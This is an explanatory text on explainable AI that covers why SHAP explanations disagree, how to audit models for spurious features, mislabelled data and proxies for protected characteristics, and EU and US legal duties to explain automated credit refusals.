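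Someone who uses a method that needs little compute to shortlist documents for one that needs more should choose both from the same family. A keyword search is a risky filter for influence functions, partly because repeated prompt templates can dominate the search results. The study didn't include retraining models without the top-ranked documents, so its results can't establish which family is right when they differ.

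### Definition, estimation error or an unstable model

Two analysts may report different SHAP values for income because they used different definitions, because their estimates contain error or because their models differ. Each cause requires a different test.

| Source of the difference | Test | If the test confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Use the same output, features, reference data and treatment of missing features; the difference disappears | Report each result with its question |
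| Estimation error | Keep the model and definition fixed and change the random seed; the difference shrinks with more samples | Use more samples and report the spread |
| Unstable model | Keep the explanation settings fixed and retrain; the results change | Limit the claim to the model that made the decision |

Definitions should come first because checking them takes almost no effort. Sarpong and Commey recommend comparing the outputs, features and reference data, then measuring each method's error against a run with more samples, before calling anything a real disagreement. They add that a disagreement is informative about the model only when the methods share these choices. Income's value is +1 when the reference data is all four borrowers and −1 when it is borrower A. Because the reference data differ, the two values don't indicate an error in either calculation.

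Sampling the reference data can produce equally large differences. An analyst who wants the values against all four borrowers but samples only two would get −1 for income with A and B, and +3 with C and D. The average over all possible pairs is +1, the correct value.

Hwang and colleagues measured this effect with 100 reference cases per run. In one example from German credit data, two runs on the same model and applicant shared none of their top three features. One listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while the other listed savings, checking account status and credit history. The researchers varied the explanation seed and the training seed separately. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 cases, and resampling the reference data caused more on the two with about 45,000.

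A stable result can still be wrong. Replacing the reference data with a few cluster centres made repeated runs more alike, but the values differed from those computed with the full data. The researchers attribute this difference to a change of definition, since the cluster centres are a different comparison group.

Retraining matters most when features are correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They prove that if equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. Their comparison with a coin flip applies only when the two features are interchangeable, which correlated features such as income and debt might not be.

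To find unstable pairs, they train at least five models and calculate

Z = average difference in importance / (standard deviation of the difference / √number of models)

They call a pair unstable if Z, ignoring its sign, is below 1.96. But the label depends on how many models the analyst trains. Suppose debt is more important than income by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between models. Z is then about 1.1 with five models and 2.5 with 25, so the same pair changes from unstable to stable. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 31% of individual models still rank income first in both cases. An auditor should therefore report that percentage alongside Z.

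Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models. In this example, the averaged ranking would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The average is useful for a general claim about the data, but it doesn't explain a refusal, because only one of those models refused the applicant.

Changing the random seed has no effect on models that train without randomness, so the auditor should retrain them on slightly different data. Least squares, for example, always gives the lender the same formula from the same four records. Deleting B's record, however, changes the weight on income from 2 to 3 and the weight on debt from −2 to −1, which makes income more important than debt.

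Changing the type of model can have a similar effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings for models that gave the same class labels on 24 datasets. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons, and disagreement was greater between tree-based and linear models than within either type. Models that agree on labels can still differ in their scores, so both explanations may be right. For example, the larger loan formula also refuses the applicant, but its SHAP values are +0.75 and −2.25.

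### What to report

Someone else can repeat an explanation only if the report includes the choices made in producing it. The table applies Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist to the loan applicant's SHAP values.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Score = 5 + 2 × income − 2 × debt, fitted by least squares to four records; explains the score, not the decision |
| Features and display | Income and debt in standard units; signed values, not rescaled |
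| Reference data | Borrowers A to D |
| Missing features | Marginal averaging |
| Groups, path or sampling | All four groups of features |
| Mathematical properties | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy, additivity |
| Approximation and seeds | Exact, no random sampling |
| Randomisation check | New weights change the values |
| Faithfulness and stability | Setting debt to the average raises the score by 2, matching its value; raising income by 0.1 changes its value by 0.2 |
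| Known weaknesses | Four records; a formula with an extra term fits them better and gives different values |

The first five items and the seventh are enough to repeat the calculation. The others help a reader judge whether to rely on the result at all.

A report on a counterfactual should give the cut-off, the distance measure, the features held fixed, the permitted ranges and the search method with its starting points. A report on influence functions should name the output, the version of the training data, the saved model, the Hessian approximation, the damping and the examples searched. A report on a prototype model should include the stored examples, the similarity formula, the last-layer weights and how the software draws the highlighted patches.

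Recording a random seed doesn't guarantee the same result. Hwang and colleagues found that in some of their KernelSHAP runs, the seed didn't affect which groups of features the software sampled. The analyst should therefore also record the software version, save the exact reference cases and repeat the run once before publishing the values.

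## Finding faults in a model

A model can do well on test data and still be faulty, because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same accidental patterns. Explanations can expose such faults, but an auditor who expects trouble can find something suspicious in almost any explanation, so it is best to decide in advance what would count as evidence of a fault.

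### An audit in four steps

1. State the suspected fault, such as "the model recognises applause by the laughter that goes with it".
2. Write down what the explanation would show if the fault were present, and what it would show otherwise.
3. Run the method on the audited model and on a clean control, a similar model trained on data without the fault.
4. Change the input or the training data, and check that the predictions change as the fault implies.

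Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, did all of this with models that recognise sounds. For each of five target sounds, they trained one model on clips that also contained a second sound and a control model on clips without it. To explain a model's predictions, they silenced parts of a clip, recorded how the output changed, and kept the tenth of the clip that mattered most. They used six audio-language models to describe these fragments and another language model to find descriptions that recurred within a class. The table compares the performance of the models trained with the second sound on test clips with and without it.

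| Target and second sound | Recall with second sound | Recall without it | Suspicious description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

Recall fell significantly for four of the five models, so those four had learned to rely on the second sound. The second sound clearly appeared in the explanations for three of them, and none of those three descriptions appeared for the controls. But the control for applause produced "beep" and "explosion", which Bolaños and colleagues attribute to abruptly cut music and captioning errors. Even a clean model can produce unexpected descriptions, so they need to be checked before they are treated as evidence of a fault.

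### Which methods can show which faults

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. For example, laughter can be a spurious feature for the label "applause". The table compares reliance on spurious features with two other common faults.

| Method | Spurious feature | Wrong or harmful training example | Protected characteristic or a stand-in for it |
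|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Yes, if it is a named input | No | Direct use; stand-ins only with data on group membership |
| Saliency map | Yes, if it is visible and present in the image | No | Only by comparison with other models |
| Counterfactual explanation | Yes, if a person can see what changed | No | Direct use |
| Influence function | Yes, if the test case brings up the right training examples | Yes | No, only records that may have contributed |
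| Prototype model | Yes, if a stored example shows it | Only if the example is a prototype | Not by itself |

Most methods can't find a wrong label because they explain the model's formula, and different sets of recorded scores can produce the same formula, as with the loan model. SHAP values, gradients and counterfactuals computed from that formula are the same whichever set is correct.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* considers prototype models less useful when the auditor receives a finished model and doesn't know which spurious feature to look for (Achara, Manickam et al., 2026).

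### Early experiments with planted faults

Researchers can measure how well explanation methods find faults by planting a fault in a model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network labelled 97% of them as the animal they had been paired with, so it had clearly learned to use the background.

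Researchers compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with a mask that covered only the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while two methods related to SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second mask, but this was an easier test because the researchers built that mask partly from maps of the background alone.

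In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw each model's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. Median ratings were 2 or 3 for a model with a spurious feature and 3 or 4 for a sound one, depending on the type of map. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps highlighted unexpected places, yet some recommended it anyway.

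Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, then asked what happens when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. They classed a model as faulty if adding the signal made it assign more than 85% of images from other classes to the class associated with that signal, and as sound if each signal did this to fewer than 10%. The table shows how closely the maps matched the tag's location when the tag was in the image.

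| Method | Hands, faulty model | Hands, sound model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag both for models that relied on it and for models that ignored it. On dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the sound model than for the faulty one. An auditor who looked only at the audited model's maps could easily have judged a sound model faulty, which is the main reason for running a control. Blur was harder to detect than the tag or the stripes, even for an auditor who knew about it.

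The researchers compared the two models' maps on images without the tag, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know about it. Similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. By their own rule of thumb, though, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so most of the maps differed between the models. But a difference doesn't show what is wrong, and the maps of two sound models can differ too.

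In a second study, only some of the 200 participants were told about possible spurious signals. Those who weren't told gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with any of the three types of explanation and 4 with predictions alone. Among those who were told, the median fell to 2 only with TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user defines with example images. When participants saw training images ranked by influence, the median was 3 for both sound and faulty models, so the rankings didn't help them tell the two apart.

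*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It introduces a measure for comparing all types of explanation on this task and argues that some may detect spurious features the auditor doesn't know about.

### Searching for unknown spurious features

A saliency map of a test image cannot highlight something that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* demonstrates this with a network trained to distinguish sheep from cows. The training images of sheep had a red square added, but the test images did not, and the network often mistook the test sheep for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which doesn't help identify the cause.

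Their own method first scores each training image z against the test image t:

score(z, t) = cosine of the angle between ∇L(z) and ∇L(t)

The two gradients show how each image's loss changes with the network's parameters. The method then takes the gradient of its score with respect to the training image's pixels. This produces a saliency map of the training image rather than the test image. For the misclassified sheep, the top training image was a sheep with a red square, and its map highlighted the square. The auditor needed only a mistake to start from, but someone still had to look at the map and recognise the problem.

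To check the maps, the researchers kept only the top-ranked 20% of pixels in a training image, trained a small network on it for one more step, and measured the loss on the test image. Over 1,000 pairs of images, the loss fell by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. They also added a coloured patch to between 0% (the control) and 100% of the dog images in another dataset. As more images had the patch, a larger share of the top-ranked pixels fell inside it.

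*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) made the problem harder by using little data. Most of its nine settings had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only eight training images for each combination that broke the misleading pattern. One network was trained to recognise smiles in photographs where smiling faces usually had a bolder watermark. Its accuracy was 94% on the validation images, but only 51% on a test set with equal numbers of every combination.

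A counterfactual exposed this fault by making the watermark bolder while leaving the mouth unchanged. Clustering the saliency maps with SpRAy was less reliable. The researchers couldn't get usable groups in four of the nine settings, even though they knew what they were looking for. In the smile setting, only six of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy put in the bold-watermark group belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually drew the clusters by hand.

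SpRAy found some patterns that nobody had planted. It grouped tissue images by a black bar that covered part of the picture, and portraits by background colour. These are useful leads for an auditor who doesn't yet suspect a specific fault, but they distracted from the stronger pattern the researchers were trying to find.

The study then compared ways to correct the networks. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small balanced set. RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to a direction in the network's activations that represents the misleading feature. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates counterfactual images and has a teacher judge whether the correct label has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the image to the training data with its original label. The table gives accuracy averaged over all combinations of label and misleading feature.

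| Task and misleading feature | Uncorrected | DFR | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 63.2% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| The same, with one rare combination instead of two | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

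CFKD did best in six of the nine settings, but its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, and one of the study's two authors helped invent CFKD. DFR and RR-ClArC used the correct group labels in this comparison. When RR-ClArC used SpRAy's labels instead, its accuracy on smiles fell from 68.7% to 57.0%, so a poor diagnosis can remove much of the benefit of a correction.

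### Mislabelled and harmful training examples

In their 2020 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues also flipped 10% of the labels for birds and dogs. They compared the map for a mislabelled training image with the map from a network trained with the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps give little sign of a wrong label. Participants in the user study rejected the model trained on wrong labels mainly because of its predictions.

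There are two common ways to search the training data for wrong labels. One is to rank the examples by loss, since a wrong label often disagrees with the model's prediction. The other is to rank them by self-influence, the influence function's estimate of how much an example's own loss would rise if the developer deleted it. For least squares with halved squared residuals, this is

self-influence = leverage × residual²

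The rankings therefore differ only because of leverage, which is high for unusual examples. Suppose the lender has five records and a model that uses only income. The correct scores all equal 5 + 2 × income, but a clerk entered 3 instead of 9 for the borrower with the highest income.

| Income | Correct score | Recorded score | Residual | Residual squared | Leverage | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
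| −1 (two borrowers) | 3 | 3 | −0.8 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 0 (two borrowers) | 5 | 5 | +1.2 | 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | −0.8 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

The wrong record pulls the fitted line so far towards itself that the model predicts 3.8 for everyone. Ranking the records by loss puts two correct ones first and the wrong one in a tie for last, while ranking by self-influence puts the wrong one first. Retraining without that record confirms the fault, because the new formula fits the other four exactly and misses the deleted score by 6 points.

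Koh and Liang found a similar advantage in 2017 when they flipped 10% of the labels in the training data for a small spam filter. Checking emails in order of self-influence repaired the data sooner than checking them in order of loss. This advantage may not carry over to large networks, where influence estimates are rougher. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* reports that influence functions often return outliers and high-loss images, and tend to return the same ones for many different test images. This is a drawback when explaining one prediction, but it may help in finding wrong labels. Even then, ranking by loss would find many of the same images with far less computation.

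A sensible search for mislabelled training examples ranks them first by loss, then by self-influence to find unusual records that loss might miss. A network that has memorised its training labels has a low loss even on the wrong ones, so the auditor should measure each example's loss with a model trained on other data. A person has to check the label of every flagged example, because a rare but correct one can rank high on both measures.

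A training example can also be harmful without being mislabelled. In the training feature attribution study, one network mistook a sheep for a dog. The two most harmful training images were a dalmatian, which looked somewhat like the sheep, and a picture containing both a dog and a sheep. Only retraining without these images could confirm that they caused the mistake. In tests on language models, deleting training examples has often had a smaller effect than their rankings suggested.

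### Protected characteristics and stand-ins

If a model receives a protected characteristic such as sex as an input, an auditor can change that input alone and run the model again. Any change in the output proves that the model uses the characteristic. A nonzero marginal SHAP value also proves this, and a counterfactual may show it.

None of these tests detects a feature that stands in for an attribute missing from the model's inputs. Suppose the lender adds a feature, with a weight of −1, that is 1 for applicants from one district and 0 for everyone else. Two equally large ethnic groups have the same average income and debt, but 80% of the first group and 20% of the second live in that district. The first group then scores 0.6 points lower on average, even though the model has no input for ethnicity.

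SHAP can show where the gap comes from. With the whole population as reference data, the district's SHAP value is −0.5 for residents and +0.5 for everyone else. It averages −0.3 in the first group and +0.3 in the second, and the difference of 0.6 is the whole gap. This works for any model because each person's SHAP values add up to their score minus the population average. The differences between the two groups' average SHAP values therefore add up to the difference between their average scores.

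This breakdown doesn't show whether the district predicts repayment in its own right or only stands in for ethnicity. The auditor can check whether residents and non-residents of the same ethnicity repay differently. If they don't, the district predicts repayment only because it reveals ethnicity. The check requires repayment records and data on ethnicity, but many lenders don't record ethnicity.

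*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* goes further and argues that no post hoc method can certify that a model judges groups by the same criteria, because this depends on causal assumptions that the data can't settle. That is a good reason not to certify a model as fair from SHAP values, but an auditor can still prove direct discrimination by finding two applications that differ only in the protected characteristic and get different results.

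With images, a person may be unable to see the stand-in at all. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, but doctors generally can't do so reliably. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a method called OSCAR for such cases. It compares three models: the one under audit, a control trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and a model trained to predict sex. OSCAR divides each saliency map into regions, ranks them by importance, and takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then calculates how far the audited model and the sex model agree after removing what each shares with the control:

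partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) / √[(1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)]

Here 1 is the audited model, 2 is the sex model and 3 is the control. If the first two have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.6 with the control, their partial correlation is 0.69.

The researchers trained networks on 10,000 chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs. In all but 50 of the images, patients with fluid were of one sex and patients without it were of the other. The partial correlation was 0.91 for one type of X-ray network, 0.79 for another, and 0.89 for a network that detected Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. As the researchers added more X-rays that broke the pattern, the correlation dropped towards zero.

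A common alternative is to test whether a simple classifier can predict a patient's sex from the network's internal activations. This classifier scored 0.924 for one of the X-ray networks and 0.909 for the balanced control, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Finding that a network encodes sex is therefore poor evidence that its diagnoses depend on sex.

To confirm the regions OSCAR had found, Achara and colleagues reduced those regions' weight inside the network and increased the weight of regions relevant to the task. The table gives the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and sex, including results for networks that recognise blond hair in portraits.

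| Task and network | No change | OSCAR's regions | Regions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Blond hair, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The results on portraits are good confirmation, especially for ResNet50. On X-rays the change barely helped, perhaps because signs of sex are spread across the image or because the fluid appears in different places. The high correlations on X-rays are evidence of a problem, but they don't locate it precisely enough to fix it. OSCAR also assumes that the images are aligned.

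Averaging the maps over all images can hide a proxy that the model relies on for only some of them. In the 2026 follow-up, Achara and colleagues calculated a separate map for each image and grouped similar maps. They found several distinct patterns within the same dataset, with different error rates, so an auditor can start with the groups where the model makes the most mistakes.

### The access an auditor needs

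Querying a model is enough to test whether it directly uses a protected characteristic. Looking for wrong labels requires the training data, and confirming their effect requires retraining the model. OSCAR needs training images with the patient's sex recorded, and gradients if it uses Grad-CAM maps. A clean control usually requires the training data too, or at least similar data without the suspected fault.

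An auditor should also compute the explanations independently, because a model's owner can manipulate the ones it supplies to make a discriminatory model look fair.

Suppose the auditor sees only the decisions and the owner's explanations for a random sample of applicants. A local explanation is a claim about similar cases, for example that more debt would lower the score of anyone like this applicant. To check it, the auditor needs other applicants similar enough for the claim to apply. If "similar" means within a band covering a tenth of the applicants on each feature, and the features are independent, one applicant in 100 qualifies when there are two features and one in ten billion when there are ten.

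Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg analyse this problem in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), where an auditor or a group of users pools the decisions and explanations they have received and checks them for consistency. The paper proves that a successful check can require an enormous number of queries, especially with many features. The number depends on how local the explanations are, meaning how small a share of cases each one covers. In complex settings, users may be unable to tell whether the explanations are made up.

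An auditor who can choose the inputs can test the claim about debt by resubmitting the same application with slightly more debt, instead of waiting for a similar applicant. They also need to know that the model they are querying is the one that made the original decisions. If they have a saved copy of the model and a log of past decisions, they can check this by rerunning old applications and comparing the scores.

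## Explaining decisions to the people they affect

An auditor with a saved copy of a lender's model can rerun a refused loan application as often as necessary, but the applicant usually just gets a letter. She may want the letter to help her understand the refusal, get a loan next time, or challenge it as a mistake, and each aim needs different information.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish seeking recourse from contesting a decision. Someone seeking recourse accepts the past decision and wants a better one in future, while someone contesting a decision suspects it was wrong. Recourse depends on features a person can change, such as debt, but a challenge often depends on ones they can't, such as race, so the same counterfactual rarely serves both aims.

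| Output | Understanding the refusal | Getting a loan next time | Challenging the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | Yes, if the letter names the comparison group | No | Rarely |
| Saliency map (gradient) | A little | For small changes only | Rarely |
| Counterfactual explanation | Yes | Yes, if she can make the change and the model stays the same | If the changed feature is wrong in her file, or one the lender may not use |
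| Influence function | No | No | Possibly, through a regulator |
| Prototype model | Yes, if this model made the decision | A little | If she can show that she differs from the stored case |

Influence functions and prototypes also raise a privacy problem. The applicant would have got the loan if the lender had trained without borrower B's record, which is a good reason to recheck that record. But the lender can't send her B's file, so a regulator would have to examine it for her.

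### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Article 15 gives that person a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22 also gives them the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

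The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted Article 15 on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU (2025) recounts that a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment's logic. The agency appealed, citing trade secrets, but an Austrian court found in 2019 that it had broken the GDPR. When CK tried to have that ruling enforced, a Vienna court asked the CJEU what the agency had to provide.

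The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the answer. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. This is in effect a counterfactual explanation, which the court suggested but did not require. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

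A credit agency can be required to give this explanation even if another company refuses the loan. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, December 2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

The EU's new consumer credit directive (2023/2225) adds rights that member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18 lets the consumer ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. The consumer can also express a view and request a review of the decision. These rights apply even if a loan officer signs off on the decision, since the processing need not be fully automatic.

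Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including most credit scoring. The person affected can ask for the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it arguably began to apply with most of the Act in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that it has no effect until the rules for those systems apply.

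In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused applicants to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. "You did not reach the qualifying score" is not an adequate reason. In a circular on complex models, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) confirmed that this duty still applies when an algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify the reasons. In a second circular on such models, it said lenders may not tick a reason on a sample form if that reason doesn't fit the case (CFPB, 2023).

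The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau called its withdrawals "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The withdrawals didn't change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific reasons, however complex their models are.

### SHAP values and counterfactuals as legal reasons

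The table shows how far each output would go towards meeting these duties for the loan applicant.

| Duty | Her SHAP values | Her counterfactual | What the lender must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Show which data counted and in which direction | Shows how different data would have changed the result | The procedure, in plain words |
| Consumer credit directive, Article 18 | Part of the logic | Part of the logic | The risks, and a review if she asks for one |
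| AI Act, Article 86, where it applies | Main elements | Main elements | The part the model played in the decision |
| Regulation B | Can supply the principal reasons | Unreliable | The reasons in words |

SHAP values suit Regulation B because its official commentary describes nearly the same calculation. To select reasons from a scoring system, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the pass mark. For a model that adds up its factors, the differences are SHAP values, with the chosen group as the reference data.

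If the four borrowers stand in for all applicants, income's value is +1 and debt's is −2, so debt is the only reason for the refusal. If the comparison is instead with applicants who just passed, whose average income is 1 and average debt is 0.5, both values are −1 and the lender should give both reasons. The commentary accepts either method, so a lender could lawfully give different reasons for the same refusal depending on which one it used.

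A list of the largest SHAP values by absolute size would be wrong in the first case, because it would include income, which raised her score. A counterfactual is an even less reliable source of reasons, because the search could return a change to her debt, her income or both.

The counterfactual is more useful under the GDPR because "Debt: −2" means little to the applicant. If a unit of income is $10,000 and she earns $45,000, the lender can tell her that it would have approved the same application with an income of $55,000. A sufficient letter would probably also state that the lender used only her income and debt, that higher income raises the score and higher debt lowers it, and that she scored 4 but needed 6. If the model used hundreds of features, the lender would have to leave most of them out, and the CJEU's general standard doesn't specify which ones.

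### Why explanations rarely overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanations give people little ground for contesting a decision. An explanation describes the model, so to find a mistake, a loan applicant has to compare the explanation with a belief about how lending ought to work, such as "similar people should get the same decision".

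In a German credit dataset, one refused applicant had asked for 1,344 marks and would have been approved for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for more money should help, but the refusal could still have been right, because the mistake could be the approval of the larger loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if two similar people deserve the same decision, a counterfactual that separates them shows only that there is an error somewhere nearby. Suppose a lender should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 0.5, but its faulty model approves only people between 0.25 and 0.75. Someone at 0.24 is refused, and the nearby counterfactual at 0.26 is approved. Both should be refused, so the approval is the mistake. (The paper uses 0.25 as the approved case, which its own formula would refuse.) The researchers also prove comparable results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that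 finds conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision.

Even this depends on a belief that can't hold for everyone, because a chain of small steps leads from any refused applicant to an approved one, so every cut-off separates some people who are almost identical. The German example also comes from a deliberately overfitted decision tree that was right 68% of the time, when approving everyone would have been right for 70% of the dataset. A better model would produce fewer absurd results for applicants to find. The loan formula produces none, since higher income always helps and higher debt always hurts, so if the applicant was refused by mistake, her counterfactual wouldn't show it.

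The paper doesn't analyse ordinary SHAP values, but they seem no better for this purpose. The applicant's values of +1 and −2 are calculated from the formula, so they would be the same even if the formula were wrong about her.

Freiesleben and colleagues set aside discrimination, where counterfactuals are most useful for challenging a decision. Huang and Grote argue that "if you were white, you would have been offered an interview" can be enough to demand a review. They also hold that evidence supports a challenge if it shows a serious possibility of error, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues want grounds for reversing the decision. The two positions are compatible, because a counterfactual can start a review even if the reviewer needs other evidence to overturn the result.

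### Evidence that could reverse a refusal

Wrong data in the file is the strongest evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues discuss. If the applicant can prove that her debt is really 0, the lender's formula gives her a 6, and the lender could maintain the refusal only by doubting its own model. A counterfactual may happen to reveal such an error. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses a mortgage because of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her the ratio she needed, she may realise that hers is already low enough. Showing people their files is a more reliable way to find these errors.

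A person can also submit evidence the model didn't use, as when a student accused of cheating produces earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information doesn't increase the average number of mistakes an ideal predictor makes. The proof assumes that the decision maker has this information about everyone, but applicants will mostly send what helps them, so the lender has to allow for what they leave out.

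Their other proposal is to tell people how often equally good models disagree about their case. The lender trains many models on the same data with the same procedure, varying arbitrary choices such as the random seed. If 30 out of 100 would approve an applicant, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of deciding her case wrongly. That figure describes the lender's way of picking a model, not the probability that her refusal was wrong. If she should be refused, the 30 approving models are mistaken and the model that refused her is right. A split vote is therefore a good reason to review a decision, but not to reverse it automatically. Reporting disagreement wouldn't help the loan applicant discussed earlier, because no linear formula with a loss of up to 4.4 gives her more than about 4.47.

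Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all this evidence, and to test the model with other inputs. The CJEU's ruling in C-203/22 doesn't go that far. A lender that describes a few variations it picked itself hasn't let the applicant decide which inputs to test.

### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote propose giving people a limited number of queries, with a case worker to help them decide what to ask. This would make it harder for a company to hide the variations that matter. A rejected job candidate might get the same result after changing only race or only sex, but an interview after changing both. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 ways to change one or more of them, and a single counterfactual chosen by the employer would probably miss the important one.

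People also know things about themselves that a company doesn't. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. If a query showed that a better test result would have got him an interview, he could combine that finding with past job reports showing that the disorder hadn't affected his work. He might not have seen the connection, which is why Huang and Grote want case workers to help.

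*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out more detailed rules. A person could request access within 30 days and make 50 queries to the version of the model that made the decision. They could appeal if changing a detail that shouldn't matter moved the result across the cut-off. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old candidate scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, so the employer would have to justify the difference.

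A different result gives someone grounds for appeal only if the detail that was changed shouldn't matter. The loan applicant can reverse her refusal by entering a debt of 0, but this gives her no grounds for appeal because debt is a legitimate reason. Under the formula that subtracts a point for living in one district, however, a resident of that district with an income of 1 and a debt of 0.5 scores 5 and would score 6 anywhere else. That resident could use the query to demand a reason for the penalty.

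A limit of 50 queries would not stop people from reconstructing a simple model, contrary to what Stewart argues. The proposed interface returns scores, so 50 well-chosen queries are enough to work out any linear formula with up to 49 features, and the loan formula takes only three queries. Returning only approvals and refusals would protect the model better but give applicants less evidence. A company could also cheat by running a fairer model for the queries than for real decisions, so Stewart recommends unannounced tests by regulators.

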